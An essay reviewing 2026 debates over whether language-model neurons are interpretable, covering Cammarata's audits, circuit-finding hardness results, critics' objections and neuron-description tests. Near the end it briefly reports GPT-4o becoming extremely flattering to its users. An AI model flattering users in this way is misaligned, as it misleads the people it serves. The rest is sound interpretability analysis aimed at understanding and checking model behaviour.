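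Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. Where a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, a larger one has separate neurons for specific kinds.

Cammarata's finding is better evidence against packing than the 99 percent figure. The last layer of InceptionV1 has 1,024 neurons for 1,000 categories, so it has little need to make categories share neurons. Much smaller networks presumably do, and the conditions for packing look ideal because a given category appears in about one photograph in a thousand and most photographs show only one category. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues suggests that neurons would combine unrelated categories, such as sports cars and mushrooms, but Cammarata found neurons for cars in general.

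The toy model may not have shown this because its features don't resemble one another, whereas real categories share parts. A neuron that already uses wheels and windscreens to detect sports cars needs few new weights to detect vans, but a whole new set to detect mushrooms. A toy network with unrelated features can't generalise, so its behaviour isn't evidence of whether a real network would generalise or pack when it could do either.

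Cammarata also tried to force packing by cutting layer 3b of the original InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining from scratch. Later layers then received only ten numbers for each part of the image. According to 雷峰网, all ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles. Two others responded to many kinds of round shape.

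The article presents this as the opposite of what superposition predicts, but I expect little packing here on either view. Curves and round shapes are common in photographs, and the toy networks dropped the less important common features instead of packing them. A layer that keeps broad curves but loses the exact angles is compatible with that result. The superposition hypothesis mainly concerns rare features, and language has many more rare features than ImageNet.

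### Recursive generalization

Many neurons still seem to respond to unrelated things, and Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing, comes to detect related things during training, and can then come to detect things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy". It then came to detect "diy", which contains them, and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron would find no obvious connection between "iy" and "do it yourself".

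The idea first appeared in what Cammarata calls a forgotten subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021). He had not yet watched neurons grow during training, but he has since, and he says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. Even in the messy layers of the original InceptionV1, the least legible neurons he could find had grown to cover reasonable neighbouring features.

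Both accounts allow a neuron to end up with a long and mixed list of things it responds to, but they lead to different predictions about the list:

| | Arbitrary packing | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|
| What the items have in common | Mainly that they seldom occur together | Each is related to at least one other |
| How a new item arrives in training | It may be unrelated to everything already there | It extends something already there |
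| What happens in a smaller network | Neurons combine more unrelated items | Neurons cover broader concepts |
| What one item tells an investigator | Little about the others | Where to look for the next one |

The Titanic neuron from Cammarata's essay illustrates the difference between packing and generalization. Texts about the Titanic often mention voyages and steam engines. Generalization gives an obvious reason for these subjects to share a neuron, while packing gives little, since it tends to separate features that occur together.

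The trouble with recursive generalization is that a patient person can connect almost anything to anything. 雷峰网 gives the example of an image neuron that first responds to rapeseed flowers, then to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. That may be what happens, but rapeseed and broccoli are also close botanical relatives, and someone who knew only those two endpoints could have cited that relationship just as confidently. The annotators in the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns in most of the random directions they examined.

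Watching a neuron during training helps test a proposed path between the items it responds to, because the links have to appear in the right order, with "diy" before "do it yourself". As a control, researchers could give the same people or AI agents random items from different neurons and count how often they find a path. If they nearly always do, finding a path in a real neuron means little.

Even a correct history doesn't make the finished neuron simple, because "do it yourself" still has nothing to do with the letters "iy". If understanding a neuron means having a short, true description of it, this depends on how many branches the neuron has and how easily an investigator can find them. Few people would guess "do it yourself" from "iy" alone, but many would try it after finding "diy". An investigator can therefore work outwards from the branches already found, which wouldn't be possible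 with an arbitrary list.

The hardest case for this account is a neuron in the smallest Pythia model that fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". It is hard to see how a response to one phrase could lead to a response to the other. EleutherAI, which trained the Pythia models, released copies saved throughout training, so someone could follow this neuron and check whether one response grew out of the other.

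### The audit of a language model

The low counts from 2023 came from language models. Cammarata recalls that OpenAI's project found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median neuron of a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

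His estimates for Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of Qwen3-8B, are very different. In preliminary audits, roughly 90 percent of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent had two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

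We can't infer from this that legibility rose from 1.7 to 90 percent because, as DeepTech points out, the models, tools and standards were all different. Counting poles rather than neurons also matters, since a neuron with two unrelated poles can count as two clean units. If 90 percent of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81 percent of neurons are clean at both poles. That is still far more than most people would have expected in 2023.

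Cammarata says the percentages depend on what one counts, and including weak activations makes a large difference. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him, so including weak activations tends to increase the number of related things a neuron seems to detect. Counting only strong activations, about 97 percent of neurons in the sets he has examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were small.

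How researchers choose which activations to examine also matters. They can take a fixed percentile, such as the top 1 percent of the times a neuron fires, or every activation above a fixed fraction of the neuron's maximum. Cammarata is somewhat against applying one standard to all neurons, because he thinks each neuron's natural range is informative.

Imperfect tools can also make a clean neuron look messy. Cammarata's team investigated the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated functions and found that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Their tool had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata doesn't think a single score is very important, but he kept a rough figure in the essay because early reviewers felt unanchored without one.

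Cammarata says only that the remaining few percent of neurons are not yet understood, so some may turn out to be orderly. A short summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) goes further and says that about 2 to 4 percent looked like arbitrary mixtures. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, or about 3.3 million poles at two per neuron, so 2 to 4 percent is between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. Those could easily include a mechanism that a safety researcher would want to rule out.

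The audit's main weakness is that someone has to decide whether two jobs are related, which is what the two sides dispute. Prediction tests avoid much of this problem. DeepTech describes one in which an AI agent studies a neuron and writes an explanation. Another agent sees only the explanation and writes new text that should make the neuron fire. Sometimes this text activated the neuron more strongly than anything the researchers had found in more than ten billion tokens of text.

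In a test of 200 randomly chosen neurons, agents also wrote near misses, which were texts close in meaning that should not have activated the neuron much. Among the explanations the researchers could evaluate, 76 percent of the texts that should have activated the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11 percent of the near misses. When Huang and colleagues audited the 2023 explanations, only 64 percent of matching strings activated the neuron at all.

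But Huang and colleagues also found that the descriptions missed half of the strings that activated the neurons. Near misses can't reveal these omissions, because they resemble the explanation, and strings that activate the neuron for an unrelated reason would not. An explanation that mentioned only "iy" could pass without anyone trying "do it yourself". High scores on these tests are therefore good evidence that the explanations are partly true, but weaker evidence that they are complete. Tigges and colleagues test neuron descriptions more extensively in a companion paper to the essay.

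### The first reactions

Some early praise was extravagant. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon called the essay an important moment in the history of science, according to 雷峰网. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI also discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during the talks.

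MIT Technology Review also spoke to sceptics, whose comments appear in *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary on the website Newsroom America. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gives the public an unrealistic idea of how much researchers understand.

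"Hunch" is too harsh a word for the vision work, because Cammarata retrained networks and could have found mixed neurons in the small ones. It fits the language-model audit better, because the audit's headline numbers depend on judgements about what counts as one job. Describing a neuron without first training another network to unpack it would make the problems easier by saving a real step. Nanda's more modest objection is harder to answer. Most neurons may be legible, but illegible neurons may never have been the field's main obstacle.

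Cammarata agrees that some people have taken his claims too far. He told MIT Technology Review that the good news has limits and isn't a full solution. Africa likewise considers it highly speculative that clean neurons could be most of what interpretability needs. Cammarata also says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, and describing each neuron on its own might miss these combinations.

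## The case that simple parts would still not add up to understanding

Take a tiny network with two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and two ReLU neurons. One neuron outputs x + y, so it counts the inputs that are on. The other outputs ReLU(x + y − 1), so it fires only when both are on. Now compare two ways of combining them:

$$\text{ReLU}(x+y) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x+y-1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{ReLU}(x+y) - \text{ReLU}(x+y-1)$$

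The left-hand formula gives 1 when exactly one input is on, and the right-hand formula gives 1 when at least one is. Both networks have the same neurons, all perfectly labeled, so a list of what makes each neuron fire doesn't distinguish the two networks.

With two neurons, this is easy to fix by adding to each label what the neuron contributes to the output. People who hold the third position think this fix fails in a large network, where each contribution changes what thousands of later neurons do. They would expect most of Qwen3-32B's behaviour to remain unexplained even if about 90 percent of its neuron poles have one main job, as Cammarata estimates.

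### A chip with no hidden parts

The best-known demonstration is *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and early Atari consoles. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors and every connection, and treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours.

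In the equivalent of an ablation study, they removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still started. Nearly half of the transistors made no difference, and nearly half were necessary for all three games. The rest mattered for only one or two, because transistors make up simple circuits, such as adders, which the games use differently. A careless researcher could have concluded that one of these transistors was specific to Donkey Kong, but none of them is.

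Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. They found some, though the chip has no brightness detectors. When they compressed the activity of all the transistors into a few patterns, they detected the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But none of the methods recovered the organisation an engineer would describe, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and registers, and these carry out instructions.

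This is good evidence that knowing every part, and being able to switch each one off, doesn't guarantee understanding. It does little to show that understanding is impossible, because engineers understand this chip very well through the levels between the transistor and the game. People designed those levels into the chip, but nobody designed any into a trained neural network, and training may not have produced them.

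In another respect, the comparison understates how much a neuron's label can tell a researcher. Every transistor is a switch, so labelling each one would tell a researcher almost nothing. Labelling a neuron as one that fires on French text distinguishes it from nearly all the others, and lets researchers predict how it will respond to French text that nobody has tried yet. The label "Donkey Kong transistor" would fail that kind of test on a fourth game.

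The chip also can't play Donkey Kong without the game's code, which is stored outside it. Prompts can serve a similar purpose for a language model. testingthewaters suggests inventing a random process, showing the model a list of observations from it, and asking for the next one. The model has to work out the process's rule from the prompt, so no neuron's label could have included that rule in advance. At best, the labels would explain how the model finds rules of this kind.

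### Descriptions too long to hold in mind

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) ask in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* whether a trained network has a compact description. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network and train it to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights, which store what it has learned about what many kinds of objects look like. The world is complicated, so an accurate account of that knowledge has to be long. They conclude that the code and the learning rule are far easier to understand than the trained network, and conjecture that the same is true of brains.

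Describing each pole in Qwen3-32B in 20 words would take about 66 million words, or some 650 books of 100,000 words each. Nobody could keep all of that in mind, even if every description were clear and true.

But a long description can still be useful. A telephone directory hardly compresses, yet anyone can learn in a minute how it works and look up a number. A language model may combine an enormous store of facts with a much smaller number of ways of using them. Lillicrap and Kording's argument applies to the facts, but nobody has shown that it applies to the ways of using them. Their alternative doesn't remove the difficulty either, because the same 100 lines of training code produce different networks from different data. Someone who understood only the code would still have to explain what the data had put into the weights.

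Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) take the argument further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They regard neural networks as complex systems, like the weather or a brain, whose large-scale behaviour comes from so many interacting parts that people can't usefully trace it to those parts. They doubt that anyone could explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a human to grasp. They would rather work from the top down, starting with patterns across populations of neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

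They also cite the field's record of methods that attracted excitement and then disappointed. That record fits their view, but also the other two. Many of those methods, including sparse autoencoders, were attempts to find the right parts. If researchers were using the wrong parts or poor tools, their failure is weak evidence about whether the right parts would have added up to understanding.

The analogy with complex systems is also less discouraging than it sounds. Physicists can't follow every molecule in a gas, but they can derive its pressure from the average motion of the molecules. Forecasters predict the weather several days ahead by applying local physical rules to millions of small blocks of air. In both cases the behavior of the whole can be worked out from the parts, though only with averaging or a great deal of computing. Averaging works for gases because the molecules are interchangeable,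 but averaging a neuron for the Titanic with a neuron for French would lose most of what matters about each. So Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that understanding networks requires higher-level descriptions, but the gas example gives little reason to think anyone could find them without looking at particular neurons.

Researchers might also extract a correct higher-level description that makes no sense to them. Mario Krenn, who works on AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to find solutions that physicists can't understand, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). He calls this the "dystopia of future science" but thinks other tools, perhaps AI ones, might break the solutions into manageable chunks.

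An experiment by Been Kim of Google DeepMind gives him some support. Kim took concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters through puzzles instead of verbal explanations. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the ideas behind the moves. So people may be able to learn a concept that has no name yet. But grandmasters are unusually well prepared to learn chess concepts, and how completely they understood these ones is hard to tell, according to Newsroom America.

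### Neurons, pairs and prompts

Much of the third position comes down to a claim about numbers, that combinations grow much faster than parts. Qwen3-32B, with its 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, shows how much faster. Suppose that 1,000 AI agents work day and night, and that each needs one minute per item:

| What the agents examine | Number in Qwen3-32B | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,638,400 | about 27 hours |
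| Neuron poles | 3,276,800 | a little over two days |
| Pairs of neurons in different layers | 1.32 trillion | about 2,500 years |
| Sets of any three neurons | about 730 quadrillion | about 1.4 billion years |

The one-minute figure is a guess, and a careful investigation of one neuron may well take an hour. At that rate the work would take about four and a half months instead of two days, which is still feasible. OpenAI covered the neurons of GPT-2 XL in 2023 with a much weaker model, and Qwen3-32B has only about five times as many. An automated reader can therefore cover the neurons and the poles, but it can't cover the pairs one at a time, even at one second per pair.

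A computer can compare every pair of neurons, though, so nobody has to read them all. The direct connection between two neurons depends on how well the earlier one's output vector matches the later one's input weights. Qwen3-32B's stream has 5,120 coordinates and each of its neurons has two lists of input weights, so calculating every match takes roughly 27 quadrillion additions and multiplications. One modern data-centre GPU can do that in about a minute.

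The hard part is knowing which of the resulting numbers matter. Turner and colleagues found that a large weight may connect two components that are never active together. The direct match also leaves out a neuron's indirect effects on later neurons, through attention or other neurons. If about 20 connections per neuron mattered, there would be 33 million to read, and the 1,000 agents would finish in just over three weeks. If one pair in a hundred mattered, they would need about 25 years. The third position is therefore much stronger if important interactions are dense than if they are sparse, and we can't tell which they are from the total number of pairs. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that larger models need more neurons for each token, which is one discouraging sign.

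The number of possible prompts is a worse problem than the number of pairs. Anyone with the weights can predict exactly what the model will do with a given prompt by running it. But Qwen3-32B has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, which allows more than 10^51 prompts of only ten tokens. Each run covers one prompt, whereas a safety researcher may want to know that *no* prompt of a certain kind leads to a certain behaviour. Understanding would be most valuable for questions like this, which are also the ones a catalogue of parts is furthest from answering.

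### What the hardness proofs rule out

Explaining one behaviour requires only the circuit of neurons behind it, rather than all trillion pairs. However, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* that finding the smallest such circuit is infeasible in general.

Their networks are layers of ReLU neurons with a yes-or-no output. A circuit is any subset of the neurons, together with the connections among them. In the local version of the problem, the task is to decide, for a given input and number *u*, whether some circuit of at most *u* neurons gives the same output as the whole network on that input. In the global version, the circuit has to match the network on every possible input.

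Both versions are NP-hard. This means that a fast method for either would also solve a large family of other problems for which computer scientists believe no fast method exists. (A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The belief is the conjecture that P ≠ NP.)

One of the proofs turns a puzzle about friendships into a network. Given a group of people, some of whom are friends, the puzzle is to say whether *k* of them are all friends with one another. Adolfi and colleagues build a network with one neuron for each person, one for each friendship, and two more. They set the weights so that *k* mutual friends exist exactly when the network has a sufficient circuit of this size:

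$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2} + k + 2$$

For three friends, the circuit has 8 neurons, with one for each of the 3 friendships, one for each of the 3 people, and 2 extra. Anyone who can tell whether an eight-neuron circuit exists can therefore tell whether the group contains three mutual friends. Three mutual friends are easy to check for by hand, but for 20 mutual friends among 1,000 people, the circuit would have 212 neurons, and there are about 3 × 10^41 groups of 20 to try.

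This network is perhaps the purest example of the third position. Every neuron has a perfect label, such as "Anna" or "Anna and Ben are friends", yet nobody knows a fast way to answer a simple question about how the neurons work together. Looking only for small circuits doesn't help, because Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem stays computationally hard even when the circuit's size is limited.

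They also proved that no fast method can guarantee a circuit arbitrarily close to the smallest size in percentage terms, or one that exceeds the smallest by at most some fixed number of neurons. These theorems don't rule out a fast method that always finds a circuit at most, say, twice as large as the smallest. Such a method would satisfy most interpretability researchers, who want a circuit small enough to study and don't much care whether a smaller one exists.

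The local problem is much easier if the circuit doesn't have to be the smallest one. A researcher can remove neurons one at a time, put back any whose removal changes the output, and repeat until no more can be removed. The result may be far from the smallest circuit, but removing any neuron left in it would change the output. This procedure is fast in the theorist's sense, but it can still be too slow in practice. A network of 1,000 neurons takes at most about 500,000 runs, while a model with 1.6 million neurons could take over a trillion.

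More importantly, NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It rules out a fast method that works on *every* network, including networks built to encode friendship puzzles, but it doesn't show that networks trained on text are among the hard ones. Finding the best weights for a network is also NP-hard in general, yet training works because good weights are enough and because real data have structure that a worst-case puzzle lacks.

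Adolfi and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They show, again assuming standard conjectures, that no fast method can be right in all but a small number of cases, or right with high probability on every case. But the cases are all possible networks, and nearly all of those look nothing like a trained model. A method could fail on many contrived networks and still work on every network that training produces. Adolfi and colleagues call their work preliminary and suggest looking for methods that use additional knowledge about the structure of the problem. Arora and colleagues found small circuits for verb agreement, so at least some useful searches succeed.

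Theorists and experimenters also may not be looking for the same thing. In their proofs, theorists remove everything outside the circuit, whereas Arora and colleagues hold it at its average value. The two tests can pick out different neurons for the same behaviour. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues that the field needs a clearer account of what computation in a neural network consists of, and that the real source of confusion is choices that look like details of how to define a circuit. If that is right, part of the obstacle is conceptual, and faster searches or more agents would not remove that part.

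### Less than 0.01 percent

Jacob Hilton, vice-president of research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wrote in response to Cammarata's essay that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026). The article reports no calculation behind the figure, and its meaning depends on what Hilton is counting.

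He can hardly mean the share of neurons with a roughly correct label, at least for open models like Qwen3-32B, unless Cammarata's audit is wrong by a factor of thousands. But such a figure is easy to reach by dividing by something other than the number of neurons. For example, a complete set of labels for Qwen3-32B would have one label for every 400,000 pairs of neurons, so the number of labels would be about 0.00025 percent of the number of pairs. Outside researchers can't examine the weights of American companies' top models at all, and testingthewaters points out that nobody outside those companies knows whether Goodfire's techniques would work on their unpublished architectures.

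Hilton's own research suggests a stricter idea of understanding. *Returning to ARC* describes the centre's aim as finding mechanistic explanations for what networks do and using them to detect misalignment. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton proposed a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability that he calls the matching sampling principle. Roughly, someone with a good explanation of a network should be able to estimate its average behaviour at least as accurately as someone who uses the same amount of computing to run it on random inputs.

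If a model does something dangerous on one prompt in ten million, a tester who runs a million random prompts has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. A good enough explanation of the model would let a researcher estimate how likely the behaviour is from the weights, without waiting for an example. A library of neuron labels may help the researcher decide where to look, but it doesn't provide that estimate.

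By that standard, researchers could have labelled nearly every neuron in a model and still understand almost none of it. This would reconcile Hilton's figure with Cammarata's, but only if Hilton had that standard in mind, which is a guess. Without a stated measure, the 0.01 percent is better read as an expert's strong opinion than as a checkable estimate. The underlying objection doesn't depend on the number, because nobody has used a catalogue of neurons to put an upper limit on how often a leading model will do something dangerous.

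### Whether there is anything left to explain

In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) reject the dispute and argue that people already understand neural networks, because people designed them, chose what they are for, and know the mathematics of every unit. A single unit does nearly the same arithmetic as logistic regression, a simple statistical method that nobody finds mysterious, and they ask why hundreds or thousands of units should be any different. They argue that people don't understand the data the network has stored, but they consider it mysticism to treat a known mechanism as unknowable.

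The two-neuron network at the start of this section shows why knowing the arithmetic of one unit isn't enough to know which computation a group of units carries out. A single logistic-regression unit can't detect that exactly one of two inputs is on, but a few units together can, and changing one weight makes them detect something else.

Knowing a network's purpose doesn't reveal how it works either. Two networks could both be trained to multiply, but one might memorise a table of products while the other works digit by digit. They have the same purpose and the same kind of units, and they agree on every product in the table, but only the second gets the right answer on larger numbers. Guest and colleagues could reply that both the table and the method are stored data, but someone would still have to find out which one a network contains. They are right that nothing here is beyond the reach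 of science, though few interpretability researchers would disagree.

Chris Potts, the Stanford researcher who called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, is more hopeful about the field than that remark suggests. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argues against the view that a complex enough system can have no useful explanation. Neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. Researchers can also record every neuron, repeat a run exactly, and change one number to see what happens, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

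Jonas and Kording had all of these advantages, yet their methods missed how their chip worked. The chip was closed, deterministic and man-made, and they could record and remove every transistor. An engineer with the same simulator would have done better by guessing that the chip contained adders and registers and then testing the guess. Full access makes a good hypothesis about the middle levels much easier to test, but researchers still have to come up with one.

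Potts also concedes that interpretability had not come close to making AI safer by August 2025. His example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely flattering to its users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for it. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave, and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment.

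One case can't show that the parts fail to add up to understanding, since OpenAI had an easier way to fix this problem. A fairer test would use behaviour nobody has seen yet. testingthewaters proposes checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does, including on gibberish, malicious prompts and the odd strings of text that make models malfunction. An explanation built from neurons could pass that test for some kinds of prompt and fail it for others, which would show where the parts add up to understanding.

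## Does a neuron in a language model do one job?

An explanation built from neurons can predict what a model will do only if the descriptions of the neurons are true. Two groups tested this in November 2026, using different models and different ideas of what a neuron's job is. Tigges and colleagues, at Goodfire, looked at how the rest of the network makes a neuron fire and how that affects later neurons. Shone and Dunlap, in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, focused on what a neuron adds to the model's output. Both groups found neurons easier to interpret than most of the field had assumed, though Tigges and colleagues do not claim that every neuron means one thing.

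### Sorting a neuron's firings by their causes

Tigges and colleagues trace how earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and how later neurons use its output, rather than starting by asking whether the texts that make it fire are related. They then cluster these small circuits, or subcircuits, into groups they call the neuron's modes.

Tracing is possible because the residual stream is a sum. A neuron's gate reading is therefore also a sum, with a separate term for each earlier component:

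$$g \cdot x = g \cdot e + \sum_j h_j\,(g \cdot w_j) + \text{attention terms}$$

Here $e$ is the token's initial representation, $h_j$ is the activation of an earlier neuron $j$, and $w_j$ is that neuron's output vector. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. A large positive term means neuron $j$ contributed a lot to opening the gate. The up reading splits in the same way, and so do the readings of later neurons. Effects that pass through attention or other neurons are harder to trace, and researchers estimate them with attribution methods.

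An invented example shows how clustering could work. Suppose a neuron fires on three passages, and three earlier neurons account for most of its reading:

| Passage | Cities neuron | US states neuron | Storms neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| A walk through Denver | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| House prices in Boulder | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| A twister near a farm | 0 | 1 | 5 |

We can compare the rows by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for rows with the same proportions and 0 for rows with nothing in common. The Denver and Boulder rows score 0.96. The twister row scores 0.12 against Denver and 0.16 against Boulder, so a clustering program would probably give it a separate mode, without anyone having to decide whether storms are related to Colorado.

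Tigges and colleagues found a neuron with a Colorado mode and a rare tornado mode. Someone who compared only the texts could attribute this to the storms on Colorado's eastern plains or to the shared ending "ado", or could just call the neuron polysemantic. The subcircuits should help decide between these explanations, because a link through weather would probably involve different earlier neurons than a link through spelling.

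Most neurons in the study had either one mode or one mode with far more causal effect than the rest. The others had only a few important modes, which the method could separate. Some neurons were still genuinely polysemantic.

This is a better way to count than asking people whether two texts are related, but it still requires some judgement. A researcher has to choose how similar two subcircuits must be to share a mode, and at a threshold of 0.1 all three rows in the example would share one. However, the researcher can fix that threshold in advance and apply it to every neuron.

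Ranking a neuron's modes by causal effect can also hide rare ones. If a neuron's tornado mode appears once in 10,000 firings, the neuron will almost certainly count as having one dominant mode. That is reasonable for predicting ordinary text, but less reassuring to someone worried about a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 conversations.

The fact that a neuron has only a few modes is evidence that neurons are meaningful units only if random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, do worse. In the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, random directions did about as well as single neurons. Tigges and colleagues ran a set of random-direction baselines and concluded that neurons are atomic units of the model's computation. Their case depends much more on the gap between neurons and those baselines than on the number of modes a typical neuron has.

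### Three tests of a description

The same researchers had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them in plain language. They then checked whether the descriptions could predict when a neuron fires, replace its activations, and help an agent write text that activates it.

To check the predictions, a judge model used a neuron's description to tell passages where the neuron fires from random text. The judge was right 95 percent of the time. But most random text is nothing like what a given neuron fires on, so even a poor description can score well. Suppose the Colorado neuron had the description "US states", and one random passage in 20 mentions a state. With equal numbers of firing and random passages, a competent judge would get all the firing passages right and 95 percent of the random ones. Its total would be 97.5 percent, higher than the reported figure, even though the description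 covers fifty states instead of one.

Accuracy of 95 percent is also less useful outside the test, where strong firings are rare. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5 percent of the time, whether or not the neuron fires strongly. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge will flag 95 correctly and 4,995 wrongly, so fewer than one flag in 50 will be right. The near misses in Goodfire's test of 200 neurons, 11 percent of which activated the neuron strongly, are a better guide to precision.

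The model's design may have made the comparison even easier. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. If the router mostly sends computer code to one expert, all of that expert's neurons will fire on code and be inactive on most random text, even if each neuron does several unrelated jobs.

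inneratom-ai found signs of this in two mixture-of-experts models. Their neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them, and they looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm grouped the tokens instead. So in those two models, much of the apparent cleanness came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, so the effect there may be smaller. A fairer detection test would draw its comparison text from tokens that the router sends to the same expert.

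The router can't explain everything, though, because Cammarata reports roughly similar results for models with and without experts. The "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe is also in a model without experts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Replacing a neuron's activations is a harder test. Ablating the neuron makes the model's predictions worse. The researchers then simulate the neuron's strong activations, token by token, from its description, and measure how much of the damage this repairs. With $L$ for the loss, the score is roughly

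$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{simulated}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{ceiling}}}$$

where $L_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the loss after the best repair that the set-up allows. Tigges and colleagues recovered 73 percent. If ablation added 0.010 to the loss and the best possible repair removed 0.008, a score of 73 percent would mean that the simulation removed about 0.0058, or 58 percent of the total damage.

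This result is more informative than the 95 percent figure. The explanation "US states" would score badly here, because the simulated neuron would also fire on Texas and Ohio and push the model in the wrong direction. The score also gives more weight to errors that affect the model's predictions, whereas the 2023 correlation scores penalised a wrong activation whether or not the model used it. But the score covers only the strong firings, and more than a quarter of the repairable damage remained.

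Finally, agents used the descriptions to write texts that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that only fitted the examples already collected would be unlikely to help anyone write such a text. But an agent needs only one of a neuron's modes to do this, so a passage about Colorado that produces a record firing is no evidence that the description is right about tornadoes.

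### Reading what a neuron adds

A neuron can fire for many reasons, but it always adds a multiple of the same output vector. Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens turns a vector in the residual stream into a ranked list of words it tends to make the model produce, immediately or later in the text.

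To build the lens, researchers work out how a tiny change to the stream $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would alter the final stream at that position and every later one. For a small enough change, the effect is proportional to the change, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian gives the proportions. They then average this matrix over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

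The model already has a matrix $W_U$ that converts its final stream into token scores. A neuron with output vector $w_{\text{out}}$ therefore gets the scores

$$W_U\, J_\ell\, w_{\text{out}}$$

apart from a final rescaling, and the tokens with the highest scores describe what it adds. The averaging matters because one prompt may put a concept to an unusual use, whereas the average shows what the vector tends to make the model say across many contexts. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and applies $W_U$ directly. It assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates, and it often gives meaningless results in earlier layers.

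The neuron that adds "John" for two unrelated facts shows why the sign matters. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so its positive activations stay weak, and the vector to read is $-w_{\text{out}}$. Applying the lens to $w_{\text{out}}$ would give the words the neuron makes less likely when it fires strongly.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. If a neuron stood for both French legal terms and the names of birds, and later layers needed both signals, its one output vector would have to contain something of each. Every French contract would then also push the model a little towards birds, and other neurons would have to cancel the push. The lens should show both subjects in the same list, but it rarely did. This is stronger evidence against arbitrary packing than a plausible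 explanation of why two texts activate the same neuron.

The lens can only name concepts that correspond to single tokens, although *Verbalizable Representations* includes extensions for longer words and phrases. It also misses most of the features a model represents, because they lie outside the part of the stream that it can put into words. For example, a neuron might add "John" together with something about grammar or text layout, and the lens would show only "John".

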